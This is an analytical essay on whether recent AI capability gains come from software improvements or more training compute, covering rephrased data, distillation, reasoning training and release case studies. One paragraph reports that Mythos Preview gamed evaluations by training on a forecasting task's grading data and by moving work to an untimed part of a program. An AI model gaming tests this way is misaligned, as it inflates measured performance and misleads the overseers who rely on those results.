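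When the amount of training data was large, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds raw web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than raw web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than raw web text, and textbook-style text alone was clearly worse, so the advantage came from combining rephrased and raw text. Generators with more than about 8 billion parameters didn't produce better training text. The benefit in these experiments thus seems to come more from reorganizing existing text than from passing on a stronger model's knowledge.

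A leading developer would probably gain less than 5x to 10x from rephrasing, because that figure comes from a comparison with unfiltered web text, and a developer who already filters carefully has less to gain. Synthetic data also seemed to help less as models grew, and the advantage of mixing in textbook-style text appeared to shrink.

The 5–10x gain also excludes the compute used to generate the text. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about 2. Training a 1-billion-parameter model, the size used in the team's tests of larger datasets, therefore takes about 6 billion operations per token. The 7-billion-parameter generator uses about 14 billion for each token it writes. With a third of the training text generated this way, that adds almost 5 billion operations per training token. Including them reduces the gain to roughly 3–6x, before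 counting the compute the generator uses to read the original pages. A developer can spread the generator's compute over several models trained on the same text, so the gain depends on how often the text is reused.

Other reported gains are of similar size. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* cites 7.7x faster training from a rephrasing project called BeyondWeb and about 8x from the filtered dataset FineWeb-Edu. It gives these figures secondhand, to argue for spending more on data. Multiplying them would overstate the combined gain, because filtering and rephrasing remove some of the same defects from web text.

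### Passing compute on through distillation

Distillation means training a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model, as with DistilBERT. When one generation of models produces training data for the next in this way, the next generation also benefits from the compute used on the first.

For example, suppose a developer trains a large model with 10^25 FLOP and never releases it. The developer uses its answers to train a smaller model with 10^24 FLOP, and the smaller model matches an older one that took 10^25 FLOP. An outsider who knows only about the released models would calculate a 10-fold software gain. But the developer used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total, so the first small model saved no compute, although training more small models from the same large one would take little extra. The apparent software gain, and any unexplained remainder that results from it, would come from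 compute the outsider didn't count.

Distillation explains gains in models trained with less compute better than it explains new performance records. In the Epoch AI review, Ho points out that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation can help a model trained with less compute approach the best existing one, but it doesn't give a developer with 10^25 FLOP a way to surpass it. He thinks distillation probably matters less for the leading models, although he sees some chance that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was partly distilled from the larger GPT-4.5.

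Developers can also have a model reason at length about a problem, then train its successor to give the same answer with less reasoning. Byrnes counts this as data progress. Neither model's pretraining budget includes the compute used for the long answers.

Ho considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of Millidge's case, because they could reduce training compute by large factors. But he is not convinced that their effect is large enough to support that case. Some studies still found very fast software progress after trying to exclude models trained in these ways.

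## Comparisons of models with and without reasoning training

The experiments described so far all studied pretraining. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model. It scored far higher on mathematics and science tests than its likely predecessor, GPT-4o. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining and from the longer answers that training made possible.

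### How a model learns to reason

A developer starts with a pretrained model and a set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a numerical answer. The model makes several attempts at each problem, writing out its reasoning and then a final answer. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used 16 attempts per problem. In the simplest version, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The training program then calculates

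advantage = reward − average reward of all attempts at that problem

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. The program adjusts the model to make the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Since the reward depends only on the final answer, any habit that leads to more right answers, such as checking a step, tends to become more common. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

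Answers usually get longer during reasoning training, but developers can limit their length. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a model trained with a penalty for long reasoning. On some tests, the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its answers again to solve more problems.

Studies that measure loss miss the gains from reasoning training, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Studies based on benchmarks detect these gains but can rarely separate the effect of better methods from that of more post-training compute.

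In late 2024, developers adopted a new training method and began to use more compute for it. At the same time, their models began to use more compute per answer. The method is a software improvement, and the reinforcement learning run counts as training compute. However, a study that converts scores into training compute will also count the benefit of longer answers as a software gain.

### A tenfold gain in pretraining compute

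In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg (2025) estimated how much more pretraining compute an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models. They then read off the compute that matched a reasoning model's score and divided it by the compute of the ordinary model that the reasoning model was probably built from.

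On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, o1 scored as well as GPT-4o would have if trained with about 9 times the compute. Ho and Berg also compared GPT-4o with o1-preview and o3, and Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also used two mathematics tests, MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME competition. The gains were equivalent to multiplying training compute by 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than those without reasoning training.

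The pairings are partly guesswork. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may include improvements other than reasoning training, in which case the estimate overstates the effect of reasoning training. The fitted curve probably errs in the opposite direction. Later GPT models had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, so the curve overstates the effect of compute and understates how much would be needed to match a reasoning model. Ho and Berg consider the result highly uncertain, but still fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on some benchmarks.

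The size of the gain from reasoning depends on the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its largest reasoning budget, gained four times as much on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI had scores for pairs of models with and without reasoning training on a range of benchmarks. Reasoning made essentially no difference on about 10% of them, and it raised scores by more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. It barely helped with creative writing or with guessing where a photograph was taken. Reasoning may help most where a program can check the answer, though reasoning models also did well on a test of open-ended, creative answers.

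### Better training or longer answers

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, Anthropic's name for a long stretch of reasoning before the answer. Ho and Berg divided the gain by crediting reasoning training with the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, and longer answers with the further improvement from turning extended thinking on. The two contributions were roughly equal. If the total gain is 10x, each is worth about 3.2x, because 3.2 × 3.2 is about 10.

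However, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one even without extended thinking, so part of the gain credited to training came from longer answers. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford reports that at equal answer length, the older model's score was only slightly below the newer one's trend. Most of the improvement needed answers about 30 times as long.

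Ord's comparison is better for estimating what training adds at a fixed answer length, but it leaves out much of the benefit the training is meant to provide. The older model had not learned to use such long answers productively, and a reasoning model limited to short answers loses most of its advantage. Much of the gain therefore requires both the training and the longer answers, so any division of the gain between them is partly arbitrary.

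### Did progress speed up?

If reasoning training was a large one-time improvement, it should appear as a break in the trend of model performance. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best ECI score grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration on four measures: the ECI, an index of mathematics benchmarks, an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, and METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure using only earlier models, then checked how well each curve predicted the scores of models released over the next six months.

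On every measure except WeirdML V2, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the test is stronger evidence for acceleration than for any particular growth rate.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, since a single straight line fitted it best. On this benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have concentrated on in reinforcement learning. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real change. The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, so progress may not have accelerated as much in other kinds of work.

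Reasoning models also tend to be newer than non-reasoning models, so the test attributes to reasoning some effects of developers' improvements in data and increases in spending over the same period. The April 2024 break in the ECI came about five months before o1's announcement, although a break estimated from so few leading models could easily be off by that much. The acceleration is good evidence that something important changed in 2024. Ho and Berg's estimate is better evidence that reasoning was a large part of that change, because they compared models that were probably closely related.

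### Was the extra progress free?

One argument for crediting software is that progress sped up without faster growth in training compute. As a rough illustration, suppose that training compute grew 4-fold a year throughout and that software initially improved 3-fold a year. Effective compute would then have grown 12-fold a year while ECI scores rose by the earlier 8 points a year. If the relationship between effective compute and ECI scores stayed the same, a rise of 15 points a year would need about 106-fold yearly growth in effective compute. Software in the broad sense would have to improve about 26-fold a year to make up the difference.

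The argument holds fairly well for the first reasoning models, because developers started with very little reinforcement learning. OpenAI increased the compute for it about 10-fold between o1 and o3. Ord gives an example in which this raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining budget. The cost rises quickly if the 10-fold increases continue:

| Reinforcement learning compute, as a share of pretraining | Total training compute, in pretraining budgets | Increase from the row above |
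|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09x |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8x |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5x |

A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that the company used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that compute for reinforcement learning cannot keep growing 10-fold every few months beyond this point, because it can then grow only as fast as the whole training budget, about 4-fold a year.

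The amount of compute early reasoning models used for reinforcement learning is also uncertain. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek used 3.75% as many chip-hours for reinforcement learning on R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, as for pretraining. Epoch AI estimated about 20% for the related model R1, measured in FLOP. Epoch AI also lists Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, whose reinforcement learning took less than 0.01% of its pretraining compute. But Microsoft first trained the model on reasoning examples written by OpenAI's o3-mini, and the figure excludes the compute used to generate them. Published figures also usually exclude the many experiments needed to find good problems and rewards.

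The argument fails if the compute used to answer questions is included. A model that writes 30 times as many tokens needs roughly 30 times the compute for every question. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of what it costs to run benchmarks, found that much recent progress was possible only with more expensive models. It also found that the price of a given level of performance had fallen 5- to 10-fold a year.

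Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) cites a similar rate and gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, but its price per token was higher, so the cost fell only about 3-fold. Falling prices make the longer answers less of a lasting burden, but a newer model's score at release may still depend on using more compute per question than its predecessor.

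### How the gains grow with compute

Ord estimated the returns to reinforcement learning from charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3. Using 100 times the compute per answer raised o1's score on the AIME from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times the compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% that way would have needed around 10,000 times the compute. If Ord is right, much of the early gain was possible only because the starting compute budgets were tiny.

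Epoch AI replied that the evidence consists of slopes read from a few points, and that better methods can make reinforcement learning much more productive. The experiments by Khatri and colleagues, which took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, show how much the method matters. They described each training run with an S-shaped curve:

score = starting score + (ceiling − starting score) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

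C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, C_mid is the amount that gives half the possible improvement, and B sets how sharply the score rises. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run accurately predicted the second half.

The best-known recipes had different ceilings. In one recipe, increasing the numerical precision of one calculation at the end of the network raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. If an old recipe can never score above 52%, no amount of reinforcement learning compute will bring it to 55%, so the new recipe's compute-equivalent gain at that score is not finite.

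Khatri and colleagues then combined the best existing techniques and removed them one at a time. Most removals slowed learning slightly and barely changed the performance ceiling. The precision fix made little difference to their main model once the other improvements were in place. Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of overlap among changes to the Transformer. Although reasoning training was a large change when it was introduced, developers can improve it through many small changes.

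The gains from reasoning training also seem to depend on pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained small models on chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Over the range they tested, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added a roughly constant number of points, and more for models that had seen more games. In their fitted model, the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to 28% as the total budget grew. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics also improved faster after longer pretraining. These results are evidence that the gain from reasoning training depends on scale, though the models were far smaller than commercial ones.

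More compute eventually stops helping if the problems stay the same. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, found that larger budgets favored more attempts per problem, but only up to a point. In one set of experiments, 512 attempts remained the best choice even when they tried up to 2,048. They expect such a limit whenever the model and problem set are fixed. Progress in reinforcement learning therefore depends partly on new problems, and supplying them is as much an improvement in data as in algorithms.

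There is also some doubt about how much new ability the training creates. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained models were usually more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but they solved fewer problems than the original models when both had 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. In such cases, the training mostly makes the model choose a good approach more reliably. This appears as a large improvement on a benchmark that allows one attempt, but someone who could check many attempts automatically would gain less.

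That wasn't true of every task. On one planning puzzle, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51% after training. In another comparison, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that appeared in none of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question, although the original model might have produced some of those approaches with more attempts.

### How much of it is software?

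Byrnes counts reasoning training, like the ability to handle images, among the changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". But on tests where models without reasoning training improve steadily with compute, one can make a rough but meaningful estimate of how much more compute they would need to match reasoning models.

The whole 10x gain counts as software in the broad sense, but it shrinks considerably once extra computation is removed. If the reasoning model used 20% more training compute, the gain falls to 8.3x. Also removing the 3.2x that Ho and Berg's division assigns to longer answers leaves about 2.6x, and Ord's comparison implies a gain smaller than that. These figures apply to a few mathematics and science tests and are too uncertain to use as precise corrections.

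Even so, a known change worth 10x is a serious exception to the premise that every known change is small. Matching it would take thirteen independent improvements of 1.2x each. If an estimated total comes from benchmark scores and covers the arrival of reasoning models, omitting this change could make the unexplained remainder up to ten times too large. The change doesn't explain any of the 22,000-fold total, because that total ends in 2023, before reasoning models arrived.

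The initial jump from reasoning training can also widen the gap only once in each developer's series of models, and it came later for Anthropic than for OpenAI. After that, both the older and the newer model have reasoning training, so the gap depends on how much the developer has expanded or improved it. That can still matter a great deal. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

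## Case studies of successive releases

An outsider needs both models' scores, the training compute of each, and a list of what the developer changed to estimate how much of a performance gap comes from compute and how much from software. The leading developers publish very little besides the scores, but two pairs of releases have attracted enough outside analysis to attempt an estimate. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and announced Claude Mythos Preview two months later, offering it only to selected partners.

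| | GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Performance gap | About 12 ECI points (estimated from benchmark scores) | About 8 AECI points (read off the developer's chart) |
| Change in training compute | Probably a decrease (inferred) | Probably an increase, size unknown (guessed) |
| Changes to software | Much more post-training, on a smaller model (inferred) | Research advances (stated by the developer, without details) |

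### GPT-4.5 to GPT-5

Until GPT-5, OpenAI used roughly 100 times as much training compute for each whole-numbered GPT model as for the one before. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor.

Most language models used to take about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Reasoning training then made post-training so much more productive that tripling its budget helped at least as much as tripling the pretraining budget. Epoch AI illustrates the savings with round numbers for a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a developer could get the same overall performance from $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The total falls from $202 million to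 $22 million, so the developer could build a better model and still spend less. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-4.5 actually cost a little less than xAI's Grok 4, which cost around $500 million.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Post-training needs many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and good training problems take months to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had expected something called GPT-5 since late 2023. So OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

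OpenAI has not disclosed the compute for either model, so all of this is inference. At the average slope in Ho and colleagues' *Rosetta Stone* paper, the gap between the two models is equivalent to a 28-fold increase in effective compute. If GPT-5 used half as much training compute as GPT-4.5, software in the broad sense contributed a factor of 56. If Epoch AI is wrong and GPT-5 used twice as much, software still contributed a factor of 14. The slope is uncertain enough to change all these figures by a factor of two or more, but compute would not explain most of the gap at any plausible slope.

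Broad software gains can therefore explain the whole performance gap between one generation and the next, even when training compute falls. The tenfold gain from reasoning training would account for a large part of the 56-fold total, better data could plausibly account for much of the rest, and a new architecture may have contributed nothing.

The comparison overstates software's contribution in a few ways. GPT-5, unlike GPT-4.5, can reason at length before it answers, so part of the gap comes from the compute used to produce answers. Epoch AI also counts only the final training run. It estimates, from press reports of OpenAI's projected spending, that the company's research compute cost about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, so the total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. If OpenAI used a larger model to write training text for GPT-5,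 some of that model's compute should arguably count toward GPT-5's total.

GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider pattern. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, even though compute for the largest training runs grew fivefold a year. Some of those large runs produced models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, that didn't clearly beat smaller rivals. *METR Time Horizons* similarly notes that after two years of doubling every 3.5 months, time horizons are about 10 times longer than they would have been on the older trend, even though developers didn't increase training compute any faster than before.

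Epoch AI forecast in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that post-training was growing so fast that it would soon make up much of the total compute budget, and that OpenAI was about to bring far more chips online. If the forecast was right, compute accounts for much more of the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, than it did for the previous step.

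### How frontier models shrank and grew again

GPT-4o, like GPT-5 after it, improved on a larger OpenAI model. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, compared with 1.8 trillion for the original GPT-4. Parameter counts had kept increasing from GPT-1 to GPT-4.

Neither company had published these sizes, so Erdil estimated them from speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens a second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Using a model of the cost of running a network on Nvidia's H200 chips, he estimated that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of GPT-4, but warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two. Evidence from models with published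 sizes supported his estimate. Meta's Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, scored better overall than the original GPT-4.

Erdil gives several reasons for the change. After ChatGPT, developers spent far more on answering questions, so a small model trained on extra text became a better investment than a large one. Developers also learned to distill large models into small ones. The move to Chinchilla's allocation favored fewer parameters and more text. Reasoning models write so many tokens that speed matters more. Developers who pay to generate high-quality training text can also put more compute into a model without making it bigger.

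A smaller model doesn't necessarily take less compute to train. Llama 3 70B has as many parameters as Llama 2 70B but used much more compute, because Meta trained it on much more text. Anyone who uses size as a stand-in for training compute will therefore credit software with gains that came from longer training.

Erdil gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation, due in early 2025, would be larger than GPT-4. The evidence since then consists mostly of guesses. In the comments on Greenblatt (2026), *My picture of the present in AI*, one reader puts GPT-5 between 300 and 900 billion parameters, based on the servers it had to fit, and another puts it near 2 trillion, based on a slide from an Nvidia presentation. They agree more closely that models grew at Anthropic, where a new type of server with more memory made larger models practical to run. The first reader guesses about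 3 trillion parameters for Opus 4 and 10 trillion for Mythos Preview. If that is roughly right, the shrinking was temporary, and models have since become far larger than GPT-4.

### The Mythos Preview jump

Anthropic published its capability index in the system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests and risks. The index combines hundreds of benchmarks and covers about 300 models. Anthropic published the scores in a chart, without a table. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives estimates from the chart of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. A pixel measurement of the chart, posted under Greenblatt's article, gives 152.6 and 161.0.

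Anthropic's earlier models had gained 15 or 16 points a year. At that rate, the jump of 8.4 points would have taken a little over six months, but it took two. Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its best models, one before a chosen breakpoint and one after, and tried three breakpoints. The second line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the first. The steepest line, which starts at Opus 4.6, rises 67 points a year, or 11 points over 61 days. That is more than the chart seems to show, so the top of the range looks too high as a measure of this one step.

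The jump may be smaller on Epoch AI's public index. When Todd reviewed the evidence in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Epoch AI had not published a score for Mythos Preview, but outsiders had converted Anthropic's figures to the public scale and got about 161, close to the existing trend. Todd had heard that even this was slightly too high because Anthropic anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI had measured Opus 4.6 at 155, so a score of 161 would make the jump 6 points. However, a commenter on Greenblatt's article found that Anthropic's scores for three earlier models were all about 2.5 points below Epoch AI's. Adding 2.5 points puts Mythos Preview at 163 or 164, a jump of more than 8 points.

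As another reader pointed out to Todd, these conversions all start from Anthropic's own data, so they can't independently confirm the jump. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and other long computer tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top of the scale. In that case both indexes could be right, because Mythos Preview may have improved more at some kinds of work than at others.

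### Research advances or more compute?

Anthropic says the gains it can identify are "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance." It interviewed the people involved, who said the AI models available at the time had not helped significantly. It withholds the details because they are commercially sensitive, though it shared more with outside reviewers.

Anthropic's statement is unusually direct evidence about unpublished methods, because a leading developer is saying that specific research advances helped produce a large jump and that it has kept them secret. But Anthropic was addressing whether AI systems had started to speed up its research, so it compared the contributions of human research and AI assistance, not those of research and compute. The statement covers only "the gains we can identify", and it could be true even if the training run was many times larger than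 the last one.

Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, expected Mythos to owe much of its improvement to larger or better pretraining. He first guessed that it took around 10^27 FLOP, then lowered this to about 5 × 10^26. The revised figure comes from a cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic, with about 500,000 of its Trainium 2 chips. Running at full theoretical speed, the cluster could do 1.7 × 10^27 operations a month. Greenblatt assumes that training lasted three months, occupied a third of the cluster and reached 30% of the theoretical speed:

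1.7 × 10^27 × 3 × 1/3 × 0.3 ≈ 5 × 10^26 FLOP

A commenter who assumed a similar training period, 300,000 chips and 40% of the theoretical speed got 1.3 × 10^27 operations. Both calculations estimate how much compute Anthropic could have used, which may differ from what it did use. Neither includes a figure for Opus 4.6, so they don't give the ratio of training compute between the two models.

Todd considers an unusually large increase in compute one of the two most plausible explanations, along with chance. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* adds that a leak described it as the first of a new tier of models above Opus. On this view, Anthropic brought forward progress it would otherwise have made later, and it can't repeat such an increase every two months. However, the article also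 notes that 10^27 FLOP is roughly what Epoch AI's long-run trend predicts for the largest training runs in early 2026. The run could still have been a big step for Anthropic if its earlier models were below that trend.

### How the software share depends on the compute ratio

A rough calculation with illustrative inputs shows how much depends on the missing ratio. It assumes that the jump is 8.4 points and that a point on Anthropic's index equals a point on Epoch AI's. The second assumption is reasonable for recent models, since the step from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is about 12 points on both. At the average slope from the *Rosetta Stone* paper, a tenfold increase in training compute corresponds to about 8.6 ECI points. The jump then equals a 9.6-fold increase in effective compute, which has to come from training compute and software together.

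| Assumed compute ratio, Mythos Preview to Opus 4.6 | Software gain | Software share (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 4.8x | 69% |
| 5x | 1.9x | 29% |

If Mythos Preview used twice as much compute as its predecessor, software improvements explain most of its performance gain, but if it used five times as much, the gain came mostly from the model's larger size, with a smaller contribution from software.

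Price alone isn't enough to tell which row is closer. A model with five times the parameters, trained on the same amount of text, takes five times the compute to train. If Anthropic also increased the text fivefold, as Chinchilla's rule recommends, the compute ratio would be 25, and we would expect a much larger jump from compute alone than Anthropic measured. But a high price can reflect scarce chips or a higher profit margin, and extra parameters may add little compute in a mixture-of-experts model.

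The estimate also depends on the slope. With the lowest of the three slopes that Ho and colleagues measured, the jump equals a 24-fold increase in effective compute, and software contributes 4.7-fold even with a fivefold compute ratio. With the highest slope, the jump equals a 6.7-fold increase, and software contributes only 1.3-fold at the same compute ratio. The Llama models used to measure these slopes are much smaller and older than Mythos Preview.

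Whatever the size of the software gain, outsiders cannot explain most of it, because Anthropic has not described the changes. Staff with access to its records could perhaps explain nearly all of it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR, which was given such access, as "confident" that Anthropic's acceleration since October 2025 did not come from faster growth in training compute. This is evidence against compute as the explanation for the year as a whole, though a single large step in compute within the year is harder to rule out.

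### Opus 4.7 as a check

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. In the system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic extended the trend of its models up to Opus 4.6 and found the new model 1.0 point above the line, within the normal scatter. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. If Anthropic had found an improvement that worked on any model, Opus 4.7 should have jumped as well.

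So the jump came from something that Mythos Preview had and Opus 4.7 lacked. It could have been a much larger pretraining run, a gain that only appears at large scale, or, if Anthropic built Opus 4.7 on an older pretrained model, a better pretraining recipe. The comparison can't show whether compute or pretraining research was responsible. It does make a general improvement in post-training less likely, since Anthropic could have applied that to both models, unless it came too late for Opus 4.7.

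Later releases suggest that one large model does not account for all of the improvement. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models by family, comparing Opus models with other Opus models. dprkay sees a substantial jump at Mythos, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. A one-time change in model size could explain the jump but not the steeper trend after it.

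The blogger nostalgebraist puts the break earlier, arguing in a late-2026 entry in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that each company sped up once, by about the same factor of two. OpenAI did so in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic did so in late 2025. Anthropic's change might then be the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later, and Mythos Preview would be one step on a steeper line rather than an exceptional model. Opus 4.7 does not fit this account well, because it was still on the old line of Anthropic's own index in April 2026. According to nostalgebraist, the public index does show a break in late 2025, so the answer partly depends on which benchmarks go into the score.

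### What inflates or hides a gap

Every calculation above assumes that the measured gap reflects a difference in general usefulness. That assumption may be wrong, because developers can train a model on problems with the same format and the same sort of checkable answer as benchmark questions, even without copying the questions themselves. Scores then rise faster than the model's usefulness elsewhere, and because training compute has barely changed, these calculations count the difference as a software gain. The effect cancels out if the developer did this equally for both models, but it widens the gap if the newer model had more of this training.

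*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may optimize more for its internal benchmarks than for public ones, which would raise its index relative to Epoch AI's. Anthropic calls the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. It used the ones it already tracks, and says that another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. When Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks, the upward bend remained, but its size varied a great deal.

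Greenblatt thinks AI systems can often complete easily checked tasks that would take the best human experts months. In April 2026, he guessed that on randomly chosen engineering tasks inside an AI company, the best model matched a typical engineer only up to about five hours of work. Being good at checkable tasks is a real skill, but a performance gap measured mostly on them overstates the improvement in other work. Greenblatt expected the difference between checkable and ordinary tasks to be smaller for Mythos than for the models of 2025, because better pretraining helps with work that reinforcement learning doesn't cover.

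A model can also raise its score by cheating. On a forecasting task in Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview found the data used for grading and trained on it. On another task, which measured how much it could speed up a training program, it moved the work to a part of the program that wasn't timed. Anthropic checked the transcripts and excluded these attempts, which would otherwise have increased the measured gap between models.

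Saturated tests mostly have the opposite effect. On the S-shaped curve that the capability indexes use, a model three units above a benchmark's difficulty should score about 95% if the slope is 1. Two more units of capability raise that only to 99%, and a few errors in the answer key could hide the difference. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which solved every challenge it attempted on one cybersecurity test. Because there are few harder tests to fix the model's position on the index, its score has wide error bars in both directions. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report the same problem at METR, where newer capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

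Tests without a maximum score avoid the problem, but they disagree with each other. These are three of Anthropic's results:

| Test | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a model's training code | 16.5x | 34x | 51.9x |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot (score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 |

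On the training code, Opus 4.6 achieved twice the speedup of its predecessor, and Mythos Preview increased that speedup by only another 50%. The earlier step therefore looks larger, and this test alone would show no jump at Mythos Preview that needs explaining. On the other two tests, nearly all the improvement came with Mythos Preview.

Inference settings, which control how a model runs when it answers, can also change a gap. Anthropic's index uses each model's highest-scoring configuration. That is a fair measure of what a model can do, but if the newer model reached its best score by reasoning for longer, part of the gap comes from extra compute per answer. Simple testing mistakes can change a gap too. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that its software had been limiting models to 200,000 tokens of input, even those that could handle a million. It reran the tests for Opus 4.6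 and updated the scores. Without the correction, a newer model tested with the full million would have had an advantage unrelated to its training.

Unreleased models make progress look more sudden than it was. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after Opus 4.6, but it had probably used Mythos internally for some time before that, so the work may have taken longer than two months. The Indian Express lists three later internal models from METR's report that finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October 2026. By dprkay's reading, two of the internal versions differ from public models of the same date by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate.

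Leaving out internal models can also change which explanation looks best. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a single step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend, but argues that the internal models rule this out. If a developer trained three models between two releases, the gap between those releases includes three rounds of changes to data, recipe and post-training, and an outsider may mistake the combined effect of many small changes for the effect of one large change.

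## An outside assessment inside one developer

Outsiders had to guess at training compute when they compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal records of compute and model performance. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates how much the company's progress has sped up and considers the causes. However, Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence before publication.

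### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

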